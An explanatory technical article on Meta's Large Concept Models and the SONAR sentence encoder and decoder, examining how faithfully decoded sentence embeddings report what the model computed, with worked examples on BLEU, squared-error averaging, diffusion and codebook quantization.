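# How reliably decoded sentence embeddings report the reasoning of a Large Concept Model

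## What a Large Concept Model computes and what its decoded text could report

A Large Concept Model (LCM) is a language model that predicts one sentence at a time. *Large Concept Models* (Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues, 2024), a paper from FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, introduced the design. An ordinary large language model (LLM) predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and would need about 27 predictions to write an average sentence from Meta's training data. An LCM predicts the next sentence as a single list of 1,024 numbers, which a separate network turns into words.

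Whether an LCM's decoded text records what the model worked out depends on how sentences are encoded as embeddings, how the model processes those embeddings, and how they are decoded back into words. Readers may assume the text is such a record because it is easy to read. No published experiment seems to test that assumption directly on an LCM, so most of the evidence is indirect.

### Sentences as lists of numbers

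An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. A network called the encoder reads the text and produces the vector. Training places texts with similar meanings close together, so the vector for "The shop shuts at six" should be close to the one for "The store closes at 6 pm" and far from the one for "Penguins cannot fly". Search engines use embeddings to compare texts by meaning. An LCM also has to turn vectors back into text, so it needs a second network, the decoder, which takes a vector and writes a sentence.

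Meta already had such a pair in *SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023), an encoder and a decoder trained chiefly to translate and covering 200 languages. The encoder computes one vector for each token of a sentence and averages them into a single vector, which is all the decoder receives. The decoder in a standard translation system can attend to every source token as it generates text, but SONAR's has no access to information that the average leaves out.

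The sample sentence is a long one about a diabetes researcher in Nova Scotia. Encoding and decoding preserved his name and university but changed "chair" to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages". Even a good decoded sentence may therefore be a paraphrase.

### One document on its way through

Take an invented document: "The old bridge closed in March. Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. The town council met on Tuesday."

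The first step is to split the document into pieces. Meta did this with Segment any Text, a model that estimates where sentences end, and capped each piece at 200 characters because SONAR handles long sentences badly. A sentence over the cap is cut at the next most plausible boundary. The bridge document splits into three pieces. Barrault and colleagues call each piece a "concept", which they define as an abstract atomic idea, though in practice it is a sentence or part of one.

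SONAR then encodes each piece separately, producing three vectors, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, of 1,024 numbers each. The encoder processes the second sentence without the first, so it cannot determine that "its piers" belong to the old bridge. Only the LCM can connect one sentence with another.

The LCM rescales the three vectors and maps them to its internal width, which is 2,048 numbers in the smaller models and 4,096 in the largest. They then pass through a stack of transformer layers, the same kind of network that LLMs use, where the prediction can draw on every earlier sentence. A final step maps the result back to 1,024 numbers, which form the predicted vector, $\hat{x}_4$. This vector is the model's only output, and the model processes no words at any point.

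The SONAR decoder turns $\hat{x}_4$ into text, which is the readout, such as "The council voted to repair the piers." The decoder could also turn the same vector into French or Burmese without rerunning the LCM.

The model uses the fourth sentence as context for the fifth. Its inputs and outputs are in the same space, so it can take $\hat{x}_4$ as input unchanged. Barrault and colleagues contrast this with an earlier sentence-level model, SentenceVAE, whose input and output spaces differ, so it has to decode each predicted sentence into text and encode the text again before it can continue. The LCM's stopping rule also compares vectors. Meta ended every training document with the sentence "End of text.", and generation stops when a predicted vector has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the vector of that sentence or to the vector before it in the sequence.

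This loop sets the LCM apart from a chatbot that writes out its thinking. In a token-based LLM, each word the model writes becomes part of its next input. In an LCM, the decoded text can inform a reader about the computation but isn't part of it, so the model would predict the same vectors with the decoder switched off.

### Ways of arriving at a vector

All the LCM variants share this loop but differ in how they choose the predicted vector. That choice is hard because most texts have many reasonable next sentences. For example, the council might vote to repair the bridge, vote to demolish it, or adjourn.

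The simplest variant, Base-LCM, uses regression. During training it sees real documents and pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between its prediction and the vector of the sentence that actually came next:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat{x}_n - x_n \rVert^2$$

Base-LCM predicts one embedding for a given context. When several sentences could come next, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average of their embeddings. The average of a sentence recommending repair and one recommending demolition may not be the embedding of any sentence.

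Two variants use diffusion, a method from image generators. Training takes the vector of the real next sentence, $x^0$, and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x^t = \alpha_t x^0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the weight $\alpha_t$ on the sentence vector shrinks and the weight $\sigma_t$ on the noise grows, until only noise is left. The network learns to recover the clean vector from the noisy one, given the preceding sentences. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in steps, usually 40 in Meta's experiments. Different starting noise can lead to a different sentence, so the model can produce "repair" in one run and "demolish" in another, whereas Base-LCM has to output a vector between the two.

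One-Tower does all this in one transformer. Two-Tower splits the work between two networks. A small one, the contextualizer, processes the preceding sentences, and a larger one, the denoiser, uses the contextualizer's output to remove noise from the next vector.

Quant-LCM builds its predicted sentence vector by adding 64 entries, one from each of 64 codebooks that Meta prepared. Each codebook contains 8,192 vectors. The first entry roughly approximates the sentence vector, and each later entry corrects part of the remaining error, so that the full sum comes close to the target. Quant-LCM-d picks each entry by its index number, much as an LLM picks a token from its vocabulary. For this variant, Meta also adapted the SONAR decoder to these summed vectors. Quant-LCM-c predicts a continuous vector and then looks up a nearby entry.

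In every variant, the decoded text can at best report the result of each step, not the computation that produced it. The decoder cannot decode the model's internal layers because their width differs from that of SONAR vectors. The partly denoised vectors inside a diffusion model do have SONAR's 1,024 dimensions, so a researcher could try decoding them, but the normal readout leaves them out.

Meta compared the variants at about 1.6 billion trainable parameters, excluding the SONAR networks, and trained them on about 1.3 trillion tokens. It then scaled Two-Tower to 7 billion parameters, partly because that variant needs less memory. The larger model trained on 2.3 billion documents, containing 142.4 billion sentences or 2.7 trillion tokens, and its context grew from 128 sentences to 2,048. All of the training text was English. Barrault and colleagues acknowledged that LCMs were still far from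 matching the leading LLMs of the time, and thought that doing so would take models of more than 70 billion parameters.

### What Meta meant by reasoning

*Large Concept Models* uses the word "reasoning" throughout and says that the model captures "the underlying reasoning process, not its instantiation in a particular language". Its example is summarization, in which a function receives five sentence vectors and returns two. The paper also argues that writing an abstractive summary, which rephrases its source instead of only copying from it, requires some form of understanding and reasoning.

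This use of "reasoning" is defensible but broad. It covers any transformation of one sequence of sentence meanings into another, and does not require a chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. When an LCM summarizes a news article, it produces only the summary, with no intermediate steps to read.

Meta's tests fit the broad meaning of reasoning. Meta trained the 1.6B models to predict the next sentence, tested them on short everyday stories, web pages, Wikipedia articles and books, and then fine-tuned them to write stories on request. It had the 7B model summarize news articles and documents of around 5,000 words, and expand short summaries into longer texts. It also tested the model on news summarization in 42 languages. The evaluation included no mathematics, logic problems or code. Barrault and colleagues gave a reason to expect trouble on such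 tasks. An LLM's training objective contrasts the right token with all the wrong ones, which matters when a task needs an exact answer, and continuous diffusion has no such contrast built in.

On XSum, a set of news articles with one-sentence summaries, the 7B LCM scored 23.71 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary, against 20.35 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Llama scored higher on a fluency classifier, at 0.941 against 0.683. On expanding CNN/DailyMail summaries, the LCM scored lower than Llama on both measures, with 30.85 against 37.76 for overlap and 0.474 against 0.844 for fluency.

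These scores measure the LCM and the decoder together. Barrault and colleagues attribute some of the difference in wording to the decoder, which learned to translate and so tends to paraphrase. A clumsy or inaccurate sentence in an LCM summary might reflect a bad prediction, or a reasonable prediction that the decoder rendered badly, and an overlap score cannot distinguish the two. Good scores on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about what the readout reports.

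In a side experiment that came closer to visible reasoning, Meta trained a One-Tower model to predict an extra vector at each paragraph break, stating a plan for what should come next. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the training plans, which were one-sentence topic descriptions. With Llama as the judge, the finished texts scored 2.82 out of 5 for coherence, against 2.74 for a model of the same size without plans, a small but statistically significant gain. Decoding a plan vector would be useful to a reader because the plan is meant to shape the sentences that follow. But the coherence score doesn't measure whether the text followed the plan.

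Meta's later work has tested the LCM on a wider range of tasks and partly moved away from its design. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, fed images and video to the LCM by mapping them into SONAR space. Their fine-tuned version, V-LCM, keeps the Two-Tower method and the original SONAR. It was also tested on question answering, which is closer to reasoning in the everyday sense than anything in the 2024 tests. It answered 76.2% of multiple-choice science questions correctly, while the best vision–language model in the comparison scored 93.1%.

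For text, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual SONAR*, built a stronger encoder and a new model, Spectrum. Spectrum still reads documents as sentence vectors, but Llama 3.2 3B writes the answer token by token. Its training uses a version of next-vector prediction only as a warm-up. Unlike the LCM, the finished model outputs no sentence vectors to decode. Outside Meta, Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues (2025), in *SONAR-LLM*, built a model that still predicts a vector and decodes it, but they trained it on the words that the frozen decoder produces. No newer text-only LCM from Meta seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the 2024 models are still the ones to examine.

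### Why the readout looks trustworthy

Most vectors inside a transformer have no ready-made translation into text. To read a hidden state from the middle of an LLM, a researcher usually has to build a tool for that particular model, and then has to consider whether the tool learned to read the state or only to produce plausible sentences about it.

The LCM seems to avoid much of this. Duquenne and colleagues published the SONAR decoder in 2023, before the LCM existed, and trained it on real sentences. Meta kept both the encoder and the decoder fixed while training the LCM, so the LCM and the decoder had no opportunity to adapt to each other. The LCM's target at each step was also the vector of a real sentence, so an accurate prediction should resemble the vectors the decoder was trained on.

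The training method gives a further reason to trust the decoded text, although this is an inference that no one has measured. During training, the LCM predicted each sentence vector from the vectors of the real preceding sentences, never from its own predictions. Training therefore put no pressure on it to hide information in its predicted vectors for later use.

The decoder's independence from the LCM has limits. Barrault and colleagues fine-tuned a second English decoder on sentence vectors with random noise added, to make it more robust to imperfect predictions from the LCM. This decoder still learned from real sentences, but its training rewarded it for writing a clean sentence from a noisy vector. That is useful for summarization, but it can hide flaws in the vector from someone trying to detect them. Duquenne and colleagues had already warned that some of the information in the original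 decoder's sentences may come from the decoder's own knowledge of language instead of the vector.

### Three links that have to hold

For the decoded text to tell a reader what an LCM computed, three things have to be true:

1. A real sentence survives encoding and decoding.
2. The decoder renders a predicted vector correctly.
3. The content of the rendered sentence is what the model goes on to use.

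Each of the three can fail while the other two hold. For example, the encoder might turn "cracks in two of its piers" into a vector that preserves only "cracks in several piers". The LCM then never receives the exact number, but a reader with the original document will assume it did. The decoder may still render every prediction perfectly, and the model may still use all the information in the decoded text.

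Decoding can lose information even if it reproduces real sentences accurately. Suppose the model predicts a vector somewhere between "repair" and "demolish", in a region where the encoder would never place a real sentence. The decoder still has to produce text, so it outputs "The council voted to repair the piers", a normal sentence that omits half of what the vector held.

Decoding fidelity is the degree to which the readout states what the vector encodes. A readout can add content that the vector lacks or omit content that it holds. Vectors have room for content that a readout omits. Meta stored its vectors at 16 bits per number, so each takes up 2,048 bytes, while the average sentence in the training data has 88 characters. A vector therefore has more than twenty times the space that the average sentence needs as plain text. The extra space may not hold any further content, but a vector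 with a short readout could still encode more than the readout states.

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the content stated in the readout drives the model's later predictions. High decoding fidelity does not guarantee it, because the model can use every earlier vector and may use any feature of the latest one.

Suppose the fourth predicted vector decodes to "The council voted to repair the piers because a new bridge would cost too much", and decoding fidelity is high because the vector does encode all of that, including the reason. The model continues with a start date in June and a warning about delays. If we replace that vector with the one for "The council voted to repair the piers because residents love the old bridge" and change nothing else, the model continues with the same date and the same warning. The argument about cost was in the original vector and was decoded accurately,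 but it had no effect on what came next. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude from the decoded sentence that the model had planned the repairs because of cost.

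## What survives when a real sentence is encoded and decoded

Encoding and decoding a real sentence is the easiest test of an LCM's decoded text. The LCM is not involved, so the decoder receives the vector that the encoder produced, and anyone can compare the output with the original. A detail that the decoder loses here may also be missing from the LCM's decoded text, even if the LCM predicted it correctly.

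SONAR's tendency to paraphrase is largely a result of how Meta trained it.

### What the training rewards

Duquenne and colleagues started from NLLB 1B, a Meta translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. They added the averaging step between the two halves and trained both together on pairs of translated sentences, minimizing a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{MT}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{MSE}} + 0.01\,L_{\text{DAE}}$$

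The translation term, $L_{\text{MT}}$, falls when the decoder gives a higher probability to the right words in the target language. Training on this term favors vectors that carry enough meaning to translate from, but the source wording matters only where it affects the translation. If "cautioned" and "warned" usually have the same French translation, the term barely rises when a vector does not clearly distinguish them.

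$L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the vector of a sentence and the vector of its translation. Reducing it moves the English and Swahili versions of a sentence towards the same point, which tends to remove information specific to either language. The encoder could bring this term to zero by giving every sentence the same vector, but the translation term discourages this because the decoder would then be unable to translate anything.

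$L_{\text{DAE}}$ is the denoising auto-encoding loss. The encoder receives a damaged copy of a sentence, and the decoder has to reproduce the original in the same language. This is the only term that directly rewards keeping the original words, and its weight is a hundredth of the translation term's.

### Copying against meaning

Duquenne and colleagues trained several versions and scored each on reconstruction and on search. They gave copying such a low weight because of how the versions with a higher weight scored.

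The reconstruction scores use spBLEU, a form of BLEU that splits text into pieces of words so that it also works for languages written without spaces. It runs from 0 to 100, and an exact copy scores 100.

The search test, xsim++, uses only the encoder. It takes a sentence in Swahili, for example, and finds the English sentence with the nearest vector. The many English candidates include the correct translation and versions of it with a changed number, name or causal relation. Choosing anything but the correct translation counts as an error. A low error rate suggests that the vectors capture small but important differences in meaning.

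The results below are averages over 200 languages.

| Training | Reconstruction (spBLEU) | xsim++ error | Translation into English (spBLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% | 33.2 |
| Translation + plain auto-encoding | 94.6 | 65.7% | 17.6 |
| Translation + 0.1 denoising | 41.6 | 26.2% | 31.6 |
| Translation + 0.1 MSE | 27.2 | 14.3% | 31.7 |
| SONAR (all three terms) | 32.4 | 15.2% | 32.9 |
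| SONAR with fine-tuned decoder | 41.7 | 15.2% | 32.7 |

Plain auto-encoding, in which the encoder receives the sentence undamaged, produced nearly perfect copies. A single vector can evidently hold almost all the words of a sentence, and Duquenne and colleagues concluded that its fixed size is not a hard limit. But the xsim++ error more than tripled, and the score for translation into English fell by almost half. Copying is easier to learn than translating, and an encoder can do it well by storing each language's words differently. The resulting vectors would be poorly suited to a model that is supposed to work with meaning independently of language.

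Denoising rewards copying less strongly, because the decoder can't simply repeat its input. At a weight of 0.1, it still raised the search error from 19.6% to 26.2%. At 0.01, alongside the MSE term, it improved reconstruction by 5.2 points and raised search error by only 0.9 points, so Meta chose that setting.

SONAR's paraphrasing is therefore mostly a design choice. The same architecture can reproduce text almost word for word if trained to do so, but its vectors then lose much of what made them attractive for an LCM.

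### How much of the loss lies in the decoder

The last two rows of the table describe the same vectors, because Duquenne and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the decoder for another 50,000 steps. For each pair of translated sentences, they picked a random point on the line between the two vectors and trained the decoder to produce the target sentence from that point. The reconstruction score rose from 32.4 to 41.7.

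At least some of the original shortfall therefore arose because the first decoder failed to use information that was in the vector. Some of the gain may also come from better guessing, and the scores can't separate that from better use of the vector. Even so, a detail missing from the decoded text is only weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

NLLB 1B's decoder has access to every token of the source sentence, so no information is lost through averaging. When asked to reproduce a sentence in the same language, NLLB scored 39.0, slightly below SONAR with the fine-tuned decoder. The comparison is not fair, because NLLB was not trained to copy. But it shows that a translation model can score badly on reconstruction even with the whole source available, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the vector was too small.

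Translation quality supports the same conclusion. On COMET, a learned metric that agrees with human judges better than BLEU does, SONAR with the fine-tuned decoder scored 85.9 into English across 89 languages, compared with 86.5 for NLLB. Out of English, it scored 84.2, compared with NLLB's 85.2. When the task doesn't require the original wording, compressing a sentence into one vector lowers the COMET score by a point or less.

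### Why the English scores are higher

The reconstruction score of 41.7 is an average over many languages that someone reading an LCM's output in English won't use. Barrault and colleagues measured reconstruction in English alone. Their base SONAR decoder scored 79.5 on FLORES, a standard set of translation test sentences, 75.9 on news, 75.7 on web pages and 70.5 on books from Project Gutenberg. The decoder they trained on noisy vectors scored between 85.6 and 88.0 on the same four sets. Both decoders used the same encoder, so this is a second case in which a different decoder recovered more of the original text.

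Unlike the 200-language averages, these figures are for English, which has far more training text than most of the 200 languages. Barrault and colleagues also report that SONAR was trained on translation into and out of English, which would give the decoder more training in English than in any other language. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, compared SONAR's internal representations of the same sentences as text and as speech across 30 languages. They found that the two matched less well for languages with less training data. This is indirect evidence about reconstruction, because they measured only the similarity between representations.

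The scoring also differs. Duquenne and colleagues used spBLEU on one part of FLORES, while Barrault and colleagues used BLEU on another, so the gap between 41.7 and 79.5 doesn't cleanly measure how much easier English is. The English scores still apply to an LCM trained and read in English. Decoding the same vectors into a language with little training data would probably produce less accurate text.

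Quant-LCM starts at a disadvantage to the other variants because, even before it predicts anything, its 64 codebooks only approximate the vector of a real sentence. Barrault and colleagues found that decoding these approximations gave only about 70% of the BLEU score of decoding the exact vectors. Fine-tuning the decoder on the approximated vectors recovered some of the difference.

### Harmless changes and harmful ones

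The sentence about the diabetes researcher, in which one pass through SONAR changed three words, shows what an English score of around 80 looks like. (What happens when someone encodes the output again is a separate question.)

The changes would mislead few readers, though "chairman" specifies a sex that "chair" left open, and "warned" is perhaps slightly stronger than "cautioned". All the names survived, as did the claim that the research is at an early stage.

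BLEU doesn't measure whether a change matters. It counts how many single words, pairs, triples and runs of four in the output also occur in the original, and takes the geometric mean of the four proportions. It also applies a penalty if the output is too short. Counting punctuation marks separately, the sentence has 40 tokens both before and after decoding, so there is no penalty here. Three tokens changed, and each one also breaks the longer runs that contain it:

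$$\left(\frac{37}{40}\cdot\frac{33}{39}\cdot\frac{30}{38}\cdot\frac{27}{37}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.82$$

Now suppose that the decoder had kept every word except "still", and had written that the research "is not in its early days". That reverses the researcher's warning. But it changes only one token:

$$\left(\frac{39}{40}\cdot\frac{37}{39}\cdot\frac{35}{38}\cdot\frac{33}{37}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.93$$

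The sentence with the wrong meaning gets a BLEU score of 93, and the acceptable paraphrase gets 82. BLEU does not give "not" extra weight, though it matters more to the meaning than "chairman".

In each of these invented examples, a harmless change and a harmful change to the same word give the same BLEU score.

| Original | Harmless change | Harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors found cracks in two of its piers. | two → 2 | two → three |
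| The bridge cannot carry lorries. | cannot → can't | cannot → can |
| The repairs may take a year. | may → could | may → will |

The third column matters most to someone using decoded text to follow a model's reasoning. A conclusion often depends on a number or a negation. Hedges also matter, because a reader who finds "will" where the vector encoded "may" will overestimate the model's certainty. All of the harmful versions read well, so nothing in the text would make a reader suspicious.

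The xsim++ results are the best available clue to how often SONAR makes such changes. The error rate was 4.8% for French, 6.5% for Russian and 7.9% for Spanish, well below the 200-language average of 15.2%. So for well-resourced languages, the encoder usually places a sentence nearer to its true translation than to a version with the wrong number or name. Barrault and colleagues also report that SONAR reconstructs text containing links, references, numbers and code "surprisingly well", although small disturbances to the vectors for such text damage the decoded output more than usual.

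Neither finding shows how often English decoding introduces harmful changes. The xsim++ test compares distances between vectors without decoding them. The vector for a sentence with the right number could lie close to the vector for one with the wrong number and still decode correctly, and a vector that passes the test could decode badly.

A simple, direct test would encode and decode pairs of English sentences that differ only in a number, a negation or a hedge, and count how often the critical word keeps its meaning. It should use both of Meta's English decoders, since a higher BLEU score doesn't guarantee fewer harmful changes.

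### What the speech results add

Duquenne and colleagues also trained encoders for speech, which gives another way to compare wording with meaning. Each speech encoder learned to map a recording to the text encoder's vector for the transcript. The text decoder then produced a sentence from that mapped vector, although it had never received speech vectors in training.

On English recordings, SONAR scored 69.7 on BLEU, against 81.3 for Whisper large v2, a speech recognition model from OpenAI. BERTScore compares texts by the similarity of their word embeddings, so a synonym can earn most of the credit for an exact match. On that measure, SONAR scored 0.951 and Whisper 0.972. SONAR's score is about 14% lower than Whisper's on BLEU but only 2% lower on BERTScore. The contrast is greater in Spanish, where SONAR scored 58.9 to Whisper's 85.3 on BLEU, and 0.936 to 0.979 on BERTScore.

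Duquenne and colleagues attribute the difference to SONAR's tendency to paraphrase what the speaker said. That is probably part of the explanation, but BERTScore also puts most results in a narrow range near the top of its scale. In Swahili, SONAR with its original decoder scored 0.808 on BERTScore, even though its BLEU score was only 17.7, which means its transcripts shared little wording with the correct ones. A BERTScore gap of 0.02 may therefore matter more than it seems to.

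BERTScore can also miss factual errors. "Two" and "three" occur in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings, so replacing one with the other should lower the score only slightly. The speech test includes recognition errors, and SONAR's English speech encoder was trained on about 4,000 hours of transcribed recordings, compared with 438,000 for Whisper. The results support the view that paraphrase explains much of SONAR's BLEU deficit, but they don't show that the facts survived.

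### Long sentences and the 200-character cap

A SONAR vector has the same size whether it represents four words or sixty, and the translated sentences used to train SONAR were rather short. Both are reasons to expect more errors when SONAR encodes and decodes long sentences.

To choose a way of splitting documents, Barrault and colleagues split 10,000 documents, containing about 500,000 sentences, with two tools, Segment any Text and SpaCy. They encoded and decoded every piece and compared BLEU scores by length. Without a cap on piece length, reconstructions were clearly worse with both tools, especially for pieces longer than 250 characters. With a cap of 200 characters, Segment any Text did slightly but consistently better than SpaCy, so Meta used it with that cap to prepare the LCM's training data.

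However, the same paper also reports that reconstruction BLEU drops by only 1–2% for long sentences, and that length has a larger effect on how well a vector tolerates noise. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Perhaps many of the very long pieces in the first test weren't proper sentences. A splitter with no length cap might leave a table or a run of headings in one piece, and SONAR could reconstruct such a piece badly for reasons other than its length.

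The cap can also separate a claim from its condition. One example is "The council will repair the piers before the summer, unless the survey that the county has ordered for April finds that the cracks have spread to the foundations, in which case it will close the bridge for good." This has more than 200 characters, so the splitter would have to cut it somewhere, perhaps before "unless". The first piece would then be "The council will repair the piers before the summer", and its vector would encode an unconditional promise. Even if SONAR reconstructed both pieces perfectly, the LCM would still have to connect the condition with the promise, and anyone who decoded only the first vector would be misled.

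Barrault and colleagues say that a sentence of more than 120 characters could reasonably count as several concepts, but that splitting it does not necessarily separate those concepts well. A split in the wrong place can also produce a short piece that tolerates noise worse than the full sentence.

### A newer encoder and decoder

*Omnilingual SONAR* replaced both the encoder and the decoder. Janeiro and colleagues built the encoder from Llama 3.2 1B and changed its attention so that each token can attend to the whole sentence instead of only the tokens before it. They took the sentence vector from a special token at the start of the input instead of averaging the token vectors. The vector still has 1,024 numbers. The decoder is also based on Llama and has 1.8 billion parameters.

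The change to the loss matters more for numbers and negations. For the base version, which covers 200 languages, Janeiro and colleagues kept the translation term but replaced the squared distance with a contrastive term, which pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together and pushes the vectors of other sentences away. In the last phase of training the base version, those other sentences included five altered versions of each original, written by Llama 3.3 70B. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", one version inserted "not" and another changed the unit to "12 special mission units". The new encoder was therefore explicitly trained to tell apart the kind of sentences that BLEU barely distinguishes.

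The finished encoder's xsim++ error was 6.1% across all the FLORES languages, against 15.3% for the original SONAR. Xsim++ inspired the doctored training sentences, but a series of shorter training runs suggests that these sentences don't explain most of the improvement. With the contrastive term alone, the error was 16.2%. Adding the translation term, which requires the decoder to write out the sentence, cut it to 9.0%, and adding the doctored sentences cut it to 7.1%. Most of the improvement in those runs came from making the vector good enough to decode.

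Janeiro and colleagues also tested reconstruction on whole documents. They encoded 100 how-to guides from the WikiLingua collection, averaging 6,725 characters each, sentence by sentence, and trained a separate model to reconstruct each document from its sequence of vectors. Its reconstructions scored 99.71 on BLEU, close to a perfect copy.

This is much higher than any score for the original SONAR, but the test was easier in some ways, because the model was trained specifically to copy and could use all of a document's vectors at once. If one vector left a name unclear, the vector for another sentence containing that name could resolve it. The result still shows that the new vectors together preserve nearly all of a document's wording, even though the loss for the base version has no term that rewards copying.

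Results from the new encoder don't show how much wording the original SONAR vectors preserve, because a different encoder produced those vectors. The new decoder also can't give a better reading of Meta's 2024 models, because those LCMs were trained on the original SONAR and predict vectors in its space, where the same 1,024 numbers represent something different.

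## When a predicted vector matches no real sentence

A vector predicted by an LCM, unlike one SONAR produces by encoding a real sentence, may not be the vector of any sentence. The model can output any point in SONAR's 1,024-dimensional space, but Barrault and colleagues describe the possible sentences below a given length as a cloud of separate points in that space. A predicted vector will therefore almost never exactly match the vector of a sentence.

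A predicted vector that narrowly misses a real sentence's embedding probably does little harm. An off-manifold vector, which lies far from the embedding of any real sentence, is more worrying because the decoder still writes a normal sentence for it, even though no sentence can match it well. How often this happens depends partly on the model's training objective.

### Why squared error leads to an average

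Base-LCM's training penalizes the squared distance between the predicted vector $\hat{x}$ and the vector $x$ of the sentence that actually came next. For a given context, $x$ can take many values. If $m$ is their average, weighted by how likely each one is, then the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2 + \lVert m-\hat{x}\rVert^2$$

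The split works because the differences between $x$ and $m$ average to zero. The model can't change $\mathbb{E}\lVert x-m\rVert^2$, which measures how much the possible next sentences vary. It can only reduce $\lVert m-\hat{x}\rVert^2$, which reaches zero when the prediction equals $m$. The best prediction is therefore the average, whether or not any sentence lies near it.

*Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) gives this proof for JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a family of models that predict the embedding of a hidden part of their input. The paper notes that when the possible answers form separate clusters, their average often falls in the empty space between the clusters.

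*The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that this averaging does more damage in text than in images. When a model predicts a hidden patch of a photograph, the remaining uncertainty is often about texture and fine detail, so the average still resembles the patch. A missing stretch of text can have completions with quite different meanings. Predicting all the missing words at once doesn't help, because squared error still averages the alternatives into one point. The same should hold for Base-LCM, which predicts a whole sentence in one step.

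Averaging matters less when the context leaves little choice about the next sentence. Suppose a document says, "Every bridge with cracked piers must close. The old bridge has cracked piers." The next sentence might be "The old bridge must close" or "So the old bridge has to shut". SONAR places such paraphrases close together, so their average should still decode to the same conclusion. Meta also fine-tuned the decoder on similar points, which lay between the vectors of translated sentences. We should therefore expect Base-LCM's readouts to be more reliable when the context forces the next step than when it allows several different ones. This follows from the mathematics, but Meta did not measure it.

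### A vector halfway between two answers

Suppose that a document has described a proposal and that two next sentences are equally likely: "The committee accepted the proposal" and "The committee refused the proposal". In this invented case, their vectors $a$ and $b$ both have length 1, and the cosine similarity between them is 0.4. The average is the midpoint, and its length follows from

$$\left\lVert \frac{a+b}{2}\right\rVert^2 = \frac{1+1+2(0.4)}{4} = 0.7$$

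so the midpoint has length $\sqrt{0.7} \approx 0.837$. The squared distance between $a$ and $b$ is $1+1-2(0.4)=1.2$. The midpoint is half as far from each of them, which makes its squared error a quarter of 1.2, or 0.3, whichever sentence comes next.

A model that picks one of the two sentences at random has a squared error of 0 when it is right and 1.2 when it is wrong. Its expected error is 0.6, twice that of the midpoint. Squared error therefore favors the midpoint, which matches neither sentence, over a vector that matches one of them. In general, a model that samples next sentences with exactly the right probabilities has twice the expected squared error of a model that predicts the probability-weighted average of their embeddings.

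If the decoder turns the midpoint into "The committee accepted the proposal", the reader sees a definite outcome even though the model's prediction favored neither outcome. The vector's reduced length might indicate this, but someone reading only the decoded text wouldn't see it.

With more possible continuations, the average becomes less specific. Suppose ten sentences are equally likely, again with vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.4 between any two. Their average has length 0.678, and its squared distance from each of the ten is 0.54. Its squared distance from an eleventh sentence, which has the same cosine with all the others but isn't a plausible continuation, is 0.66. With two continuations, these squared distances were 0.3 and 0.9. An average over many sentences is almost as close to a wrong sentence as to the right one.

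### How diffusion settles on one sentence

Meta also trained its diffusion models with squared error, so at each noise level the network's best estimate of the clean vector is still an average. But the network takes a noisy vector as input as well as the preceding sentences, and the average gives more weight to sentences that fit both.

Generation starts with a vector of pure noise, which contains no information about the outcome, so the best guess weights "accepted" and "refused" equally. After some denoising steps, the vector might happen to be slightly nearer to "accepted", and the weights might become 70% and 30%. The next guess moves the vector further in that direction. By the last step, the weights might be 99% and 1%, so the average is almost exactly the vector for "accepted".

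This process reduces averaging but doesn't rule it out. If the network estimates the weights incorrectly and finishes with 90% on one sentence and 10% on another, the predicted vector still contains a small part of the second sentence. Barrault and colleagues acknowledge that small modeling errors could produce vectors that don't decode into a valid sentence.

Diffusion also takes more computation, since it runs 40 steps per sentence instead of Base-LCM's single pass. Its output depends on settings that Base-LCM doesn't have, such as the scale of the starting noise. The decoded text fitted its context best when Meta set this scale between 0.5 and 0.7, and higher values usually gave longer sentences.

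Another setting, the guidance scale, could itself push predictions away from real sentences. During generation the network makes one prediction $c$ that uses the preceding sentences and another, $u$, that ignores them. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the two. At Meta's default scale of 3, this amounts to

$$c + 2(c-u)$$

which lies beyond $c$ on the line from $u$. Meta then rescaled the result, using a method that image researchers developed to prevent overexposed pictures. Stronger guidance made the decoded text fit its context better, but it also moved the predicted vector further from the true next sentence. Barrault and colleagues' explanation is that the model stays closer to the preceding sentences. Overshooting may contribute too, since nothing ensures that a sentence lies beyond $c$.

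A diffusion LCM also doesn't output a probability for the sentence it chooses. An LLM gives a probability for every token, so a reader can check whether "refused" was nearly as likely as "accepted". With a diffusion LCM, the reader would have to rerun the step many times from different starting noise and count the outcomes. This is slow, but it would show whether another sentence was nearly as likely, which a single readout can't show.

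### What codebooks avoid and what they lose

Quant-LCM builds its vector one codebook entry at a time, so it can commit to one sentence early. For example, Quant-LCM-d can assign 50% probability to an entry that leads towards "accepted" and 50% to one that leads towards "refused", then pick one. Each later choice depends on the sum of the entries chosen so far, so the remaining entries can fit the first.

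Quant-LCM-c comes closer to averaging. Meta trained it with a squared-error loss to predict the remaining part of the vector, so its raw output at each step is again an average. The model settles on one option only when it replaces that output with a nearby codebook entry.

Quantization makes the vectors less precise. Reconstruction reaches about 70% of the unquantized BLEU score, so an English score of 80 would drop to about 56. The adapted decoder recovers part of this loss. In training, it sometimes had to write the full sentence from a sum that left out up to a third of the codebooks.

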